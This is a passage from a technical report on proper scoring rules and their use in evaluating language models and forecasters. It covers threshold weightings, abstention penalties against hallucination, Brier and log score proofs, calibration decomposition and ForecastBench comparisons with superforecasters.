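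It is easiest to state with losses. Let r be the reported probability of yes. At threshold t, the forecaster loses 1 − t if the answer is yes and it had not bet (r ≤ t), and loses t if the answer is no and it had bet (r > t). These are the amounts by which the forecaster's threshold score falls short of the best choice in hindsight. With a weight w(t) on each threshold, the total loss is

- if the answer is yes: the integral of (1 − t)w(t) over thresholds from r to 1
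- if the answer is no: the integral of t·w(t) over thresholds from 0 to r

The McCarthy–Savage formula explains why every proper rule for a yes/no question is a mixture of threshold rules, up to amounts that depend only on the outcome. The formula's convex function G is always a straight line plus a weighted sum or integral of kinked curves max(0, q − t). The weight at t is the rate at which G's slope increases there, or G's second derivative where G is smooth. The straight line contributes only those amounts, and each kinked curve gives a threshold rule. The mixture is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

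Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, list the weights that Buja and co-authors found for three common measures.

| Measure for a yes/no question | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) |
| Brier loss, halved | 2 at every threshold |
| Accuracy | everything at t = 1/2 |

Anyone can check the entries by integrating. If the answer is yes, the log weights give the integral of 1/t from r to 1, which is −ln r, and the constant weight gives the integral of 2(1 − t) over the same range, which is (1 − r)².

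The weight that the log loss gives a threshold grows without bound as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 have slightly more total weight than those between 0.25 and 0.75. Under the Brier loss, the second range has more than fifty times the weight of the first.

Buja and co-authors also introduced a family of rules that contains all of these as members or limits. Its weights are proportional to

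t^(α−1) · (1 − t)^(β−1)

which is the shape of the beta distribution from statistics. Setting α = β = 1 makes the weights equal and gives the Brier score. Setting both to 0 gives the log score, though the weights then have no finite total. As the two numbers grow together, the weight gathers around one half, and the rule approaches accuracy. With α = β = 8, more than 96% of the weight already lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Unequal values shift the weight to one side: α = 2 and β = 8 put the average threshold at 0.2. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used both of these settings as rewards in training.

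### Choosing the weights

As with the tornado warnings, the threshold t equals the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat when the chance of disease exceeds 0.1. Choosing the weights of a scoring rule therefore amounts to guessing which decisions people will base on the forecasts.

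Schneider and colleagues turn this into a test. They call a measure *decision-aligned* for a family of decisions if, for some set of weights, it ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness in those decisions. For yes/no decisions, the log loss, the Brier loss and accuracy pass. The expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fails for every choice of weights. The effect of changing one forecast on the calibration error depends on the other forecasts, whereas the usefulness of a treatment decision depends only on the patient being treated.

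They nevertheless call the weights of all three passing measures pathological. The log loss concentrates its weight on cases where one kind of error does almost no harm, so always treating or never treating would be good enough. Accuracy weights both errors as equally harmful, and the Brier loss is based on no assumption about how harmful they are.

The choice of weights can change which of two models scores better. Suppose a clinic has four equally large groups of patients, with disease chances of 2%, 16%, 50% and 90%. Model A reports the correct chances for the two high-risk groups but 9% for both low-risk groups. Model B reports the correct chances for the low-risk groups but 70% for both high-risk groups. Model A has the lower Brier loss, because confusing 50% with 90% produces much larger squared errors than confusing 2% with 16%. But if the clinic treats everyone whose reported chance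 is above 10%, it treats both high-risk groups under either model and the 16% group only under model B. If that group has 250 patients, treating it catches 40 cases and gives 210 patients unnecessary treatment. If a missed case counts nine times as much as an unnecessary treatment, the benefit is 360 and the harm is 210. Model B also has the lower loss under beta weights with α = 2 and β = 8, which concentrate on low thresholds.

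Schneider and colleagues propose that evaluators choose the weights to match plausible decisions. They report that the resulting measures tracked the models' usefulness in benchmark experiments and case studies where conventional measures did not. An evaluator who knows the application can list the likely cost ratios, convert each into a threshold, and give more weight to decisions that are frequent or have high stakes. It is sensible to give every range of thresholds some weight, because the rule can't distinguish between probabilities within a range that has none.

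"Pathological" seems too harsh for equal weights, though. The builder of a public benchmark often doesn't know how people will use the forecasts, and equal weights are a reasonable way to represent that uncertainty. Accuracy is proper under the definition used here, although Schneider and colleagues also describe it as not proper and its place in the table as a coincidence. All its weight is at one half because its V-shaped G has its only kink there.

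### What is lost with three or more outcomes

With longer lists of outcomes, every decision under uncertainty still generates a proper scoring rule, as Foster and Hart (2026) note in *Proper Calibeating*, so a designer can still build rules by weighting decisions. But decisions between two options are no longer enough to build every proper rule. For example, they can't produce the modal-guess rule for the football match.

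The possible beliefs about the match form a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of a home win, a draw and an away win. A rule with two options divides the triangle along one straight line from edge to edge. The modal-guess rule divides it into three regions, whose borders run from the centre to the midpoints of the sides. If this rule were a mixture of two-option rules, its G would be a mixture of their Gs. Its G is linear inside each region, and a mixture of convex functions can be linear in a region only if the functions in it are linear there too. Each two-option rule's G has a kink along its dividing line, so that line would have to lie entirely along the borders. No straight line across the triangle can do that, because no two of the three borders form a straight line.

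With three outcomes, the designer needs decisions with three options as well as two, and a single weight curve between 0 and 1 no longer describes every rule. Some rules still break down into thresholds. For example, the Brier loss for the match is the sum of three yes/no losses, one for each result, and each of these is a mixture of thresholds with equal weights.

### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

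Accuracy for a system that may abstain is a threshold rule with t = 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. On almost every benchmark, it argues, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than a copy that admits it is unsure, so developers who select for benchmark scores will select for guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

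Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, since a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 text gives 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty. One model can be best at every stated threshold, but if the penalty is unstated, a model that abstains often is best under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains is best under others. They also suggest making the change in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since those would outweigh a separate test for hallucination.

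Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It uses the term "open rubric" for questions that include their scoring rule, and adds an experiment with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The experiment tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the average score without and with the safeguard.

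| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Right minus wrong, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the first column of scores, the safeguard prevented errors but lowered every model's score, which supports the complaint about accuracy. The gains in the middle column are weaker evidence, because the experimenters used a different safeguard there, one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. In the last column, which uses a threshold of one half, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. It also raised all four when the experimenters penalized wrong answers without telling the models. GPT-5's score, for instance, rose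 from 0.05 to 0.28. So the penalty alone is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models followed the scoring rule poorly even when it was stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

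Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, as results from two smaller OpenAI models show. When the scoring was not stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate in that test, but when both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so most of o4-mini's apparent advantage had come from guessing more often.

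There are reasons to doubt the proposal. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use and can also show whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also ignores hedged answers and the difference between small and large mistakes. Accuracy scoring certainly rewards guessing, but the causal claim is less secure, because the experiment measures how a safeguard changes scores and not how much benchmark scores have shaped the models that companies release.

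Instead of testing a few thresholds, a benchmark could ask for a confidence and cover them all. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues object that explicit probabilities can make replies unnatural, such as a claim to be 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. That is a good reason to let a deployed model abstain, but a weaker one in a test, where nobody has to read the replies and a stated confidence provides more information per question.

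### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A threshold in the prompt is useful only if the model changes its behaviour when the threshold changes. Wu and colleagues tried early on to train a model to do this, but failed. They put a random threshold t in each prompt and rewarded the model with 1 for a correct answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, but the trained model gave false answers about equally often at every threshold. They blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once, while other researchers suspected that a single model lacks the capacity to adapt to every attitude to risk.

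He and colleagues attribute the failure to how the training method normalises rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses with positive results. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. Each wrong answer earns −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, both cases give about 0.58 for each abstention and −1.73 for each wrong answer, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

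Leaving out the division restores the signal, but penalties near t = 1 are then so large that they dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)^b. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. At b = 1 the reward is the original threshold rule, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At b = 0 it is the reward used by Wu and colleagues. The choice of b also sets the weights of the mixture. When thresholds are drawn evenly, b = 1 weights them equally, as the Brier score does, while b = 0 weights them by 1/(1 − t), which favours high thresholds. Training starts at b = 0 and moves steadily to b = 1.

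They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half were questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. The threshold was 0 in a tenth of the prompts and otherwise a random value up to 0.9. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold had almost no effect on three comparison methods, including a reproduction of Wu and colleagues' training. When told to answer everything, the new model got 57.4% right, against 58.2% for a model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong, so learning to abstain reduced accuracy only slightly.

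The smaller model still missed the strictest target, reaching 81% accuracy when the prompt required 90%. The larger model's average shortfall was only 0.001 when the researchers pooled all the questions, but it was 0.368 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training. The model abstained more on that set, which improved its average threshold score from −0.309 to −0.132, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero. Abstention matters most on questions like these, so the method has not yet solved the problem that motivated it.

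He and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained on the reward y − (c − y)², applying the threshold to the confidence those models stated. The stated-confidence method had a higher average threshold score over all questions for the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and a lower one for the larger model (0.236 against 0.261). Each setting had only one training run, so neither difference is strong evidence. The directly trained model allowed finer control over abstention. On competition mathematics, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the threshold moved in steps of 0.01, even up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The other model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold between those steps had no effect.

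Keeping b at 1 throughout training left the model almost unresponsive to the threshold. Keeping it at 0 worked early but made the abstention rate swing sharply. All these rewards have the same best policy at every threshold between 0 and 1, so a proper reward determines the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

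## The Brier score

The Brier score grades every probability in a report, including those for outcomes that did not happen. It compares the report with the list that a clairvoyant would have written, which has 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences:

L(p, i) = (p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if outcome i occurred and 0 otherwise. L is a loss, although most people call it a score. If the home side wins the football match, the honest report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a loss of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

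On a yes/no question, a forecaster who reports r for yes also reports 1 − r for no. Both numbers are off by the same amount, so the formula gives 2(r − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Brier's 1950 definition counts both terms, but most people who score yes/no questions now keep only one, which gives (r − y)². The same report is best under either version, but the losses are twice as large under Brier's. For example, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 under Brier's definition and 0.25 under the one-term version. From here on, this report uses the one-term version for yes/no questions and the full sum for the football match.

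### Proof that the honest report is best

Take one outcome j that the forecaster believes has probability qⱼ, and suppose it reports pⱼ. The squared difference is (1 − pⱼ)² with probability qⱼ and pⱼ² otherwise. Its expected value is

qⱼ(1 − pⱼ)² + (1 − qⱼ)pⱼ² = (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

Both sides multiply out to pⱼ² − 2pⱼqⱼ + qⱼ. Adding up over the outcomes gives

expected loss = Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)² + Σqⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

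The second sum does not depend on the report. The first sum is the squared distance between the report and the belief, which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a misreport worsens the expected score by exactly that squared distance.

For the match, the second sum is 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. The table shows each report's loss under each result and its expected loss.

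| Report | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.380 | 0.780 | 0.980 | 0.620 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.001 | 1.941 | 1.941 | 0.971 |
| Nearly flat (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.663 |

All three reports had the same accuracy. Under the Brier score, the overconfident report does much worse than the nearly flat one, even though its loss is almost zero in half of all matches. It also does worse than reporting one third for each result, which requires no knowledge of football and always gives a loss of 0.667.

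The honest forecaster's 0.62 is the lowest expected loss that anyone who knows only these chances can achieve. No forecaster can expect a Brier score of zero when the outcome is partly a matter of chance, although people sometimes judge a score by how close it is to zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) treats each patient in a medical study as a biased coin with an individual risk, which is also the best possible prediction for that patient. A model that knew every patient's risk exactly would still have an average loss well above zero if many of the risks were near one half.

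### Bounded losses and the outcomes that did not happen

The loss can't exceed 2, or 1 in the halved version, and it reaches that limit only when a forecaster is certain of something that turns out false. One very bad forecast therefore can't dominate an average over hundreds of questions. This is useful when the report comes from counting a language model's sampled answers, because a reported zero may only mean that a rare answer didn't appear in twenty samples. The disadvantage is that the loss barely penalizes false certainty about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, reporting zero adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss in the halved version.

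Two forecasters can give the actual outcome the same probability and still have different losses. If the home side wins, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a loss of 0.375 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of 0.5. The formula explains why:

L(p, i) = (1 − pᵢ)² + the sum of pⱼ² over the outcomes that did not happen

For a fixed pᵢ, that last sum is smallest when the forecaster spreads the remaining probability evenly. The second forecaster put half the probability on a draw, which did not happen, and squaring penalises one large error more than two small ones with the same total. A report can even have a lower loss than another that gave the actual outcome more probability. For example, (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a loss of about 0.454, compared with 0.5 for the report that split its probability between a home win and a draw.

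Some people object to this because the home side won, so the division of probability between the other results looks irrelevant. This property doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, as the proof shows, but it can determine the result of a comparison based on few questions. The score also ignores any order among the outcomes. A draw is in some sense closer to a home win than an away win is, yet (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same loss after a home win.

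### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier loss mixes the quality of the forecasts with the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two. We group the yes/no forecasts by their stated probability. Group k contains the forecasts of rₖ, and the event happened in a fraction fₖ of them. Let f be the fraction of all questions that resolved yes.

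Within a group, the identity from the proof applies with the observed fraction in place of the belief:

average loss in group k = (rₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Now average over the groups, weighting each by its number of forecasts. The fractions fₖ average to f, so the average of fₖ² is f² plus the average of (fₖ − f)². Substituting that in gives

average loss = average of (rₖ − fₖ)² − average of (fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

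The first term, *calibration*, measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and smaller is better. Murphy called it reliability. The term with the minus sign, *resolution*, is large when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with very different frequencies. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions.

The table below shows a hundred invented rain forecasts, divided into groups. Each entry in the last two columns is the group's squared gap multiplied by its share of the days.

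| Stated chance | Days | Rainy days | Observed fraction | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.070 |

The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average loss is 0.005 − 0.070 + 0.21 = 0.145. Improving calibration by replacing 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the loss by only 0.005. The forecaster would gain much more from finding out which of the thirty "0.4" days will be wet.

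Resolution depends on the observed fractions, not on the stated probabilities. If this forecaster had swapped its two extreme probabilities, saying 0.9 on the fifty days in the first row and 0.1 on the twenty days in the third, the resolution would still be 0.070, but the calibration term would rise from 0.005 to 0.421. For questions with more outcomes, the same split works if each group contains identical whole reports and the squares are summed over all the outcomes. It then reveals the miscalibration of the forecaster who gives every match result one third, who would pass a check that pools the three results. If the observed fractions equal the match's true chances, the calibration term is 0.047, which is the difference between 0.62 and 0.667.

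The split is informative only when each group contains many forecasts. If every forecast had a different probability, such as 0.412 or 0.413, each group would contain one question. Every observed fraction would then be 0 or 1, and the calibration term would equal the entire loss, however good the forecaster. Evaluators avoid this by using wider bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the loss.

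### Why calibration error cannot serve as the score

The *expected calibration error* is a popular summary in machine learning. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed fraction, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. For the rain forecasts, the error is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

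Someone who says 0.3 every day has a calibration error of zero but no idea which days will be wet. Their Brier loss is 0.21, against 0.145 for the real forecaster. Calibration error ranks the two in the wrong order because it leaves out resolution. Similarly, if a language model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly and writes "70%" beside every answer, its calibration error on that benchmark is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

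The measure can also reward a false report. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.7 on ten questions and only six of the events happened. The forecaster is now certain that the next event will happen. If the forecaster reports 1, the ten old forecasts still have a gap of 0.1, and the overall error is 0.091. If the forecaster reports 0.7 instead, seven of the eleven events given that forecast will have happened, and the overall error falls to 0.064. Under the Brier score, the false report of 0.7 adds a loss of 0.09, while reporting 1 adds no loss.

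Paleka and colleagues use their conclave example to argue against calibration. The forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, while the one who gives five front-runners 10% each looks badly calibrated, because one of the five, or 20%, becomes pope. But the second forecaster has the better Brier score, with an average loss of about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

The example slightly overstates calibration's weakness. With five men in the bin and one pope to elect, the observed fraction can only be 0% or 20%, so an accurate 10% will look wrong in any single conclave. Over many conclaves, both forecasters could be calibrated. Calibration would then not distinguish between them, so it still can't be the only measure.

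Calibration error is still worth computing because it shows whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low, which is usually easier to fix than a lack of information. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

### Rare events and questions near one half

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability b and reports b has an expected loss of b(1 − b). This loss is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%. When a benchmark mixes such questions, the uncertain ones account for most of the average loss and most of the room for improvement.

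The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If an accident has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster reports 1 in 100, the expected loss rises by 0.009² = 0.000081. Reporting 0.509 for a fair coin raises the expected loss by the same amount. An insurer would care a great deal about the first error and not at all about the second, but the Brier score penalizes them equally because it gives equal weight to every decision threshold, and few thresholds lie between 0.001 and 0.01.

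Paleka and colleagues work out how this affects a ranking, using a hypothetical benchmark of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only reports the base rate on the 50% questions. Another has no insight into the 5% questions but lowers its loss on the 50% questions to 0.15.

| Forecaster | Loss on coin flips | Loss on rare events | Average |
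|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The third forecaster wins comfortably. A loss of 0.15 takes skill, roughly enough to sort the questions into those with an 82% chance and those with an 18% chance. But the second forecaster did something remarkable, identifying the two or three rare events among fifty without a false alarm, and this can lower the average loss by at most 0.024.

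Paleka and colleagues add that no skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of questions, this holds only if the rare events have a base rate of about 1% or less. Telling 40% events from 60% events lowers the loss by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Perfect foresight of 5% events lowers it by 0.0475, nearly five times as much.

One remedy is to divide each question's loss by the loss expected from reporting the base rate. In the example, the rare-event expert removes 100% of the baseline loss on half the questions and none on the rest, for an average of 50%. The coin-flip expert removes 40% on its half, for an average of 20%, so the ranking reverses. The rule stays strictly proper if the evaluator fixes the base rates in advance, because dividing then only reweights the questions, but it may not be proper if the evaluator calculates the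 baseline from the outcomes. For a 1-in-1,000 event the divisor is about 0.001, so one such event that does happen can outweigh all the other questions in the average. I think it is usually better to report the losses on common and rare events separately than to rely on a single number.

### How ForecastBench uses the score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about future events. Its human comparison group consists of *superforecasters*, people who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the design as of October 2025. The benchmark poses 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the other half from public data series, asking for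 instance whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date. The overall result weights the two halves equally.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the newest models have answered entirely different ones. Their raw Brier losses are not comparable, because the uncertainty term differs between the two sets of questions. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the loss. For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier loss of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.9 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.01, and a forecaster who said 0.95 has an adjusted loss of 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075. The forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so the adjustment preserves the incentive to be honest. Data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench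 fits a statistical model in which each loss is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and uses the question's number as its difficulty.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has displayed a *Brier Index*. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as (1 − √average Brier loss) × 100%. Always saying 0.5 gives 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. A forecaster who always placed a probability of 0.706 on whatever then happened would get an index of 70.6%. An index of 70.6% does not mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right.

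The first version of that post claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score improves. Two readers objected, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim. With a single question, the square root turns the squared error into the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an index of 58% from reporting 0.7 and 70% from reporting 1. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average loss becomes nearly predictable, and in their simulation it was very small with ten independent questions. The index leaves the ranking unchanged, since ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging.

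### Language models and superforecasters

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier loss of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had a loss of 0.131. By early March 2026 the superforecasters' lead had narrowed slightly, with losses of 0.086 against 0.103, or 70.6% against 67.9% on the index.

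In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values mean only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

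On market questions alone, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecaster median. The latest detailed figures, from a forum analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, are for 11 August 2026, when Cassi's index was 76.6% and the superforecasters' was 75.6%. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3% in April, and their forecasts had not changed since. It fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted loss before taking the square root, and that average had risen by 36.9%. Indices from different months are therefore not comparable, and the adjusted loss is the better number to quote.

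Market questions raise a further difficulty because the forecasters see a market price, which is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculates that submitting the displayed price would score 70.9%, and that three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better. When the benchmark's operators ran their own models with and without the price, the median index was 68.1% with it and 51.5% without it, barely above the index for always forecasting 0.5.

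Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market and found 442 significantly worse and none significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The adjusted loss uses the market price on the due date, which is a harder standard than the earlier price the forecasters were shown, although the analysis describes the entries as losing to the earlier price. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the due-date price, with adjusted losses of −0.022 and −0.017. The superforecasters' figure rests on 57 resolved questions, so the difference between the two is well within the noise.

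Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but some of its objections are sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the comparison is partly an extrapolation, that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers can now study the templates for the data questions. Its *Not So Fast* adds that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices.

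No difficulty adjustment is needed when all forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale, effectively a draw (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Together with ForecastBench, this result makes rough parity on short-term yes/no questions quite credible, but a clear AI lead remains unproven. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 human forecasts used in its comparison.

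## The log score

A forecaster who reports zero for an event with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier loss. Under the log score, the same report makes the expected loss infinite. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the outcome that occurred:

S(p, i) = ln pᵢ

Probabilities never exceed 1, so the log score is never positive, and a forecaster who was certain of the right outcome gets the maximum of 0. The *log loss* is the log score with its sign reversed. Here are the log losses for the three football reports, with true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

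| Report | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.693 | 1.204 | 1.609 | 1.030 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.020 | 4.605 | 4.605 | 2.313 |
| Nearly flat (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.079 | 1.109 | 1.109 | 1.094 |

Reporting one third for every result gives a loss of 1.099 whichever result occurs. The nearly flat report barely improves on that, and the overconfident one has more than twice the loss.

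### Proof that the honest report is best

A forecaster who believes q and reports it expects a score of Σqᵢ ln qᵢ. If it reports p instead, it expects Σqᵢ ln pᵢ. The shortfall is

D(q‖p) = Σqᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

which statisticians call the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Outcomes with qᵢ = 0 contribute nothing to the sum. To show that the divergence is never negative, we use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible,

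−D(q‖p) = Σqᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σqᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σpᵢ − Σqᵢ ≤ 0

The divergence is zero only when pᵢ = qᵢ for every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper. For the match, the divergence is 1.283 for the overconfident report and 0.064 for the nearly flat one.

The divergence can change when the believed and stated probabilities are swapped, unlike the corresponding squared distance for the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the honest probabilities and states the overconfident ones loses 1.283, while one who does the reverse loses 0.596.

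The honest forecaster's expected loss, 1.030, is the *Shannon entropy* of its belief, a standard measure of uncertainty (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012, *Proper Local Scoring Rules*). The expected score function G is therefore the negative of this entropy.

If one forecaster's log score on a question is higher than another's by ln 2, or about 0.693, the first gave twice as much probability to the outcome that occurred. Over many questions, a forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. Statisticians call that product the *likelihood*, so, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, fitting a model by maximizing its average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation.

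Log scores therefore also measure how strongly the results favour one forecaster over another. Suppose we start with even odds on whether the honest or the nearly flat forecaster has the right chances. If the results match the true proportions exactly, Bayes' rule moves the odds in favour of the honest forecaster to only 1.9 to 1 after ten matches, but to about 600 to 1 after a hundred.

### Only the probability of what happened counts

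The log score depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurs. Statisticians call such a rule *local*. The reports (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same log loss after a home win, although their Brier losses differ.

With three or more outcomes, locality leaves almost no choice of rule. Every smooth, strictly proper local rule has the form

S(p, i) = λ ln pᵢ + bᵢ

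where λ is a positive constant and bᵢ depends only on the outcome. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, cite a 1979 paper by Bernardo for this theorem. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits an earlier proof by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and shows that the theorem holds even without the assumption of smoothness.

With smoothness, the proof is short. Write the score for outcome i as fᵢ(pᵢ), with a separate function for each outcome. Suppose an honest forecaster with belief q considers moving a small probability d from the draw to the home win. Its expected score changes by about

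d × [q₁f₁′(q₁) − q₂f₂′(q₂)]

If the bracket is not zero, either the move or its opposite raises the expected score. Honest reporting is optimal only if the bracket is zero, so q₁f₁′(q₁) = q₂f₂′(q₂) at every belief that gives all outcomes positive probability.

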